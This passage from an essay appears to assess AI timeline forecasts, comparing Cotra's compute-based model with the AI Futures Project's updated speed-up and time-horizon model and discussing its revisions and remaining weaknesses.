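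Others updated in the same direction, though not always as far. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many people were updating late, because AI companies had been describing their faster pace for months.

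If the November forecast is right, the December 2025 revision went in the wrong direction. The authors had moved their model's date back largely because they expected less help from AI before full automation, and METR's evidence contradicts them most on that point. It's too early to be sure, since neither the automated coder nor the superhuman researcher has arrived. But revisions of years in both directions within 12 months suggest that the method is imprecise.

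### Which faults remain?

The most important improvement is to the compute requirement. Cotra's distribution for it covered 22 orders of magnitude, and almost no result from 2025 could have narrowed it much. A requirement based on speed-up or time horizon can be updated whenever somebody measures a new model. The newer model also draws its parameters from ranges, which answers Hobbhahn's objection to fixed values. It predicts intermediate quantities too, so a check in November 2026 could show that it had given the actual outcome less than a 4% chance. Cotra's forecast of transformative AI offered no comparable check in its first five years.

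Frequent revision is also an improvement. In August the authors found that they had ignored the time needed to retrain a model before it can benefit from new algorithms. Including that time made very fast takeoffs less likely. They also corrected their assumption that AI wasn't yet speeding up progress, which had begun to bias their dates.

The compute requirement still depends on a guess, which used to be about the size of a brain and is now about the speed-up, revenue or time horizon at which AI can replace every programmer. These newer quantities are much more closely related to what is being forecast, but nobody has observed the threshold for any of them. To forecast progress after AI replaces every programmer, the model still needs an estimate of the returns to research, which forecasters can't get from growth rates alone.

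Measuring progress with a single number has become harder to defend since 2020. The AI Futures Project calls the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught", and its website now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index by default. The index doesn't solve the problem, because the model assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of index points.

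Some of the inputs are also rough or missing. Halstead noted in August that nobody had updated the model's projections of compute and other inputs since December, although he had become more optimistic about investment. Lifland worried that a shortage of training data could slow progress in ways the model doesn't represent. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up hardware research, so Halstead and Lifland both adjusted its results by hand to allow for it.

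Since August 2026, the forecasts have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, which makes them harder to score in one respect. If governments or companies slow development, a missed date won't count against the model unless somebody can work out when the AI would otherwise have arrived.
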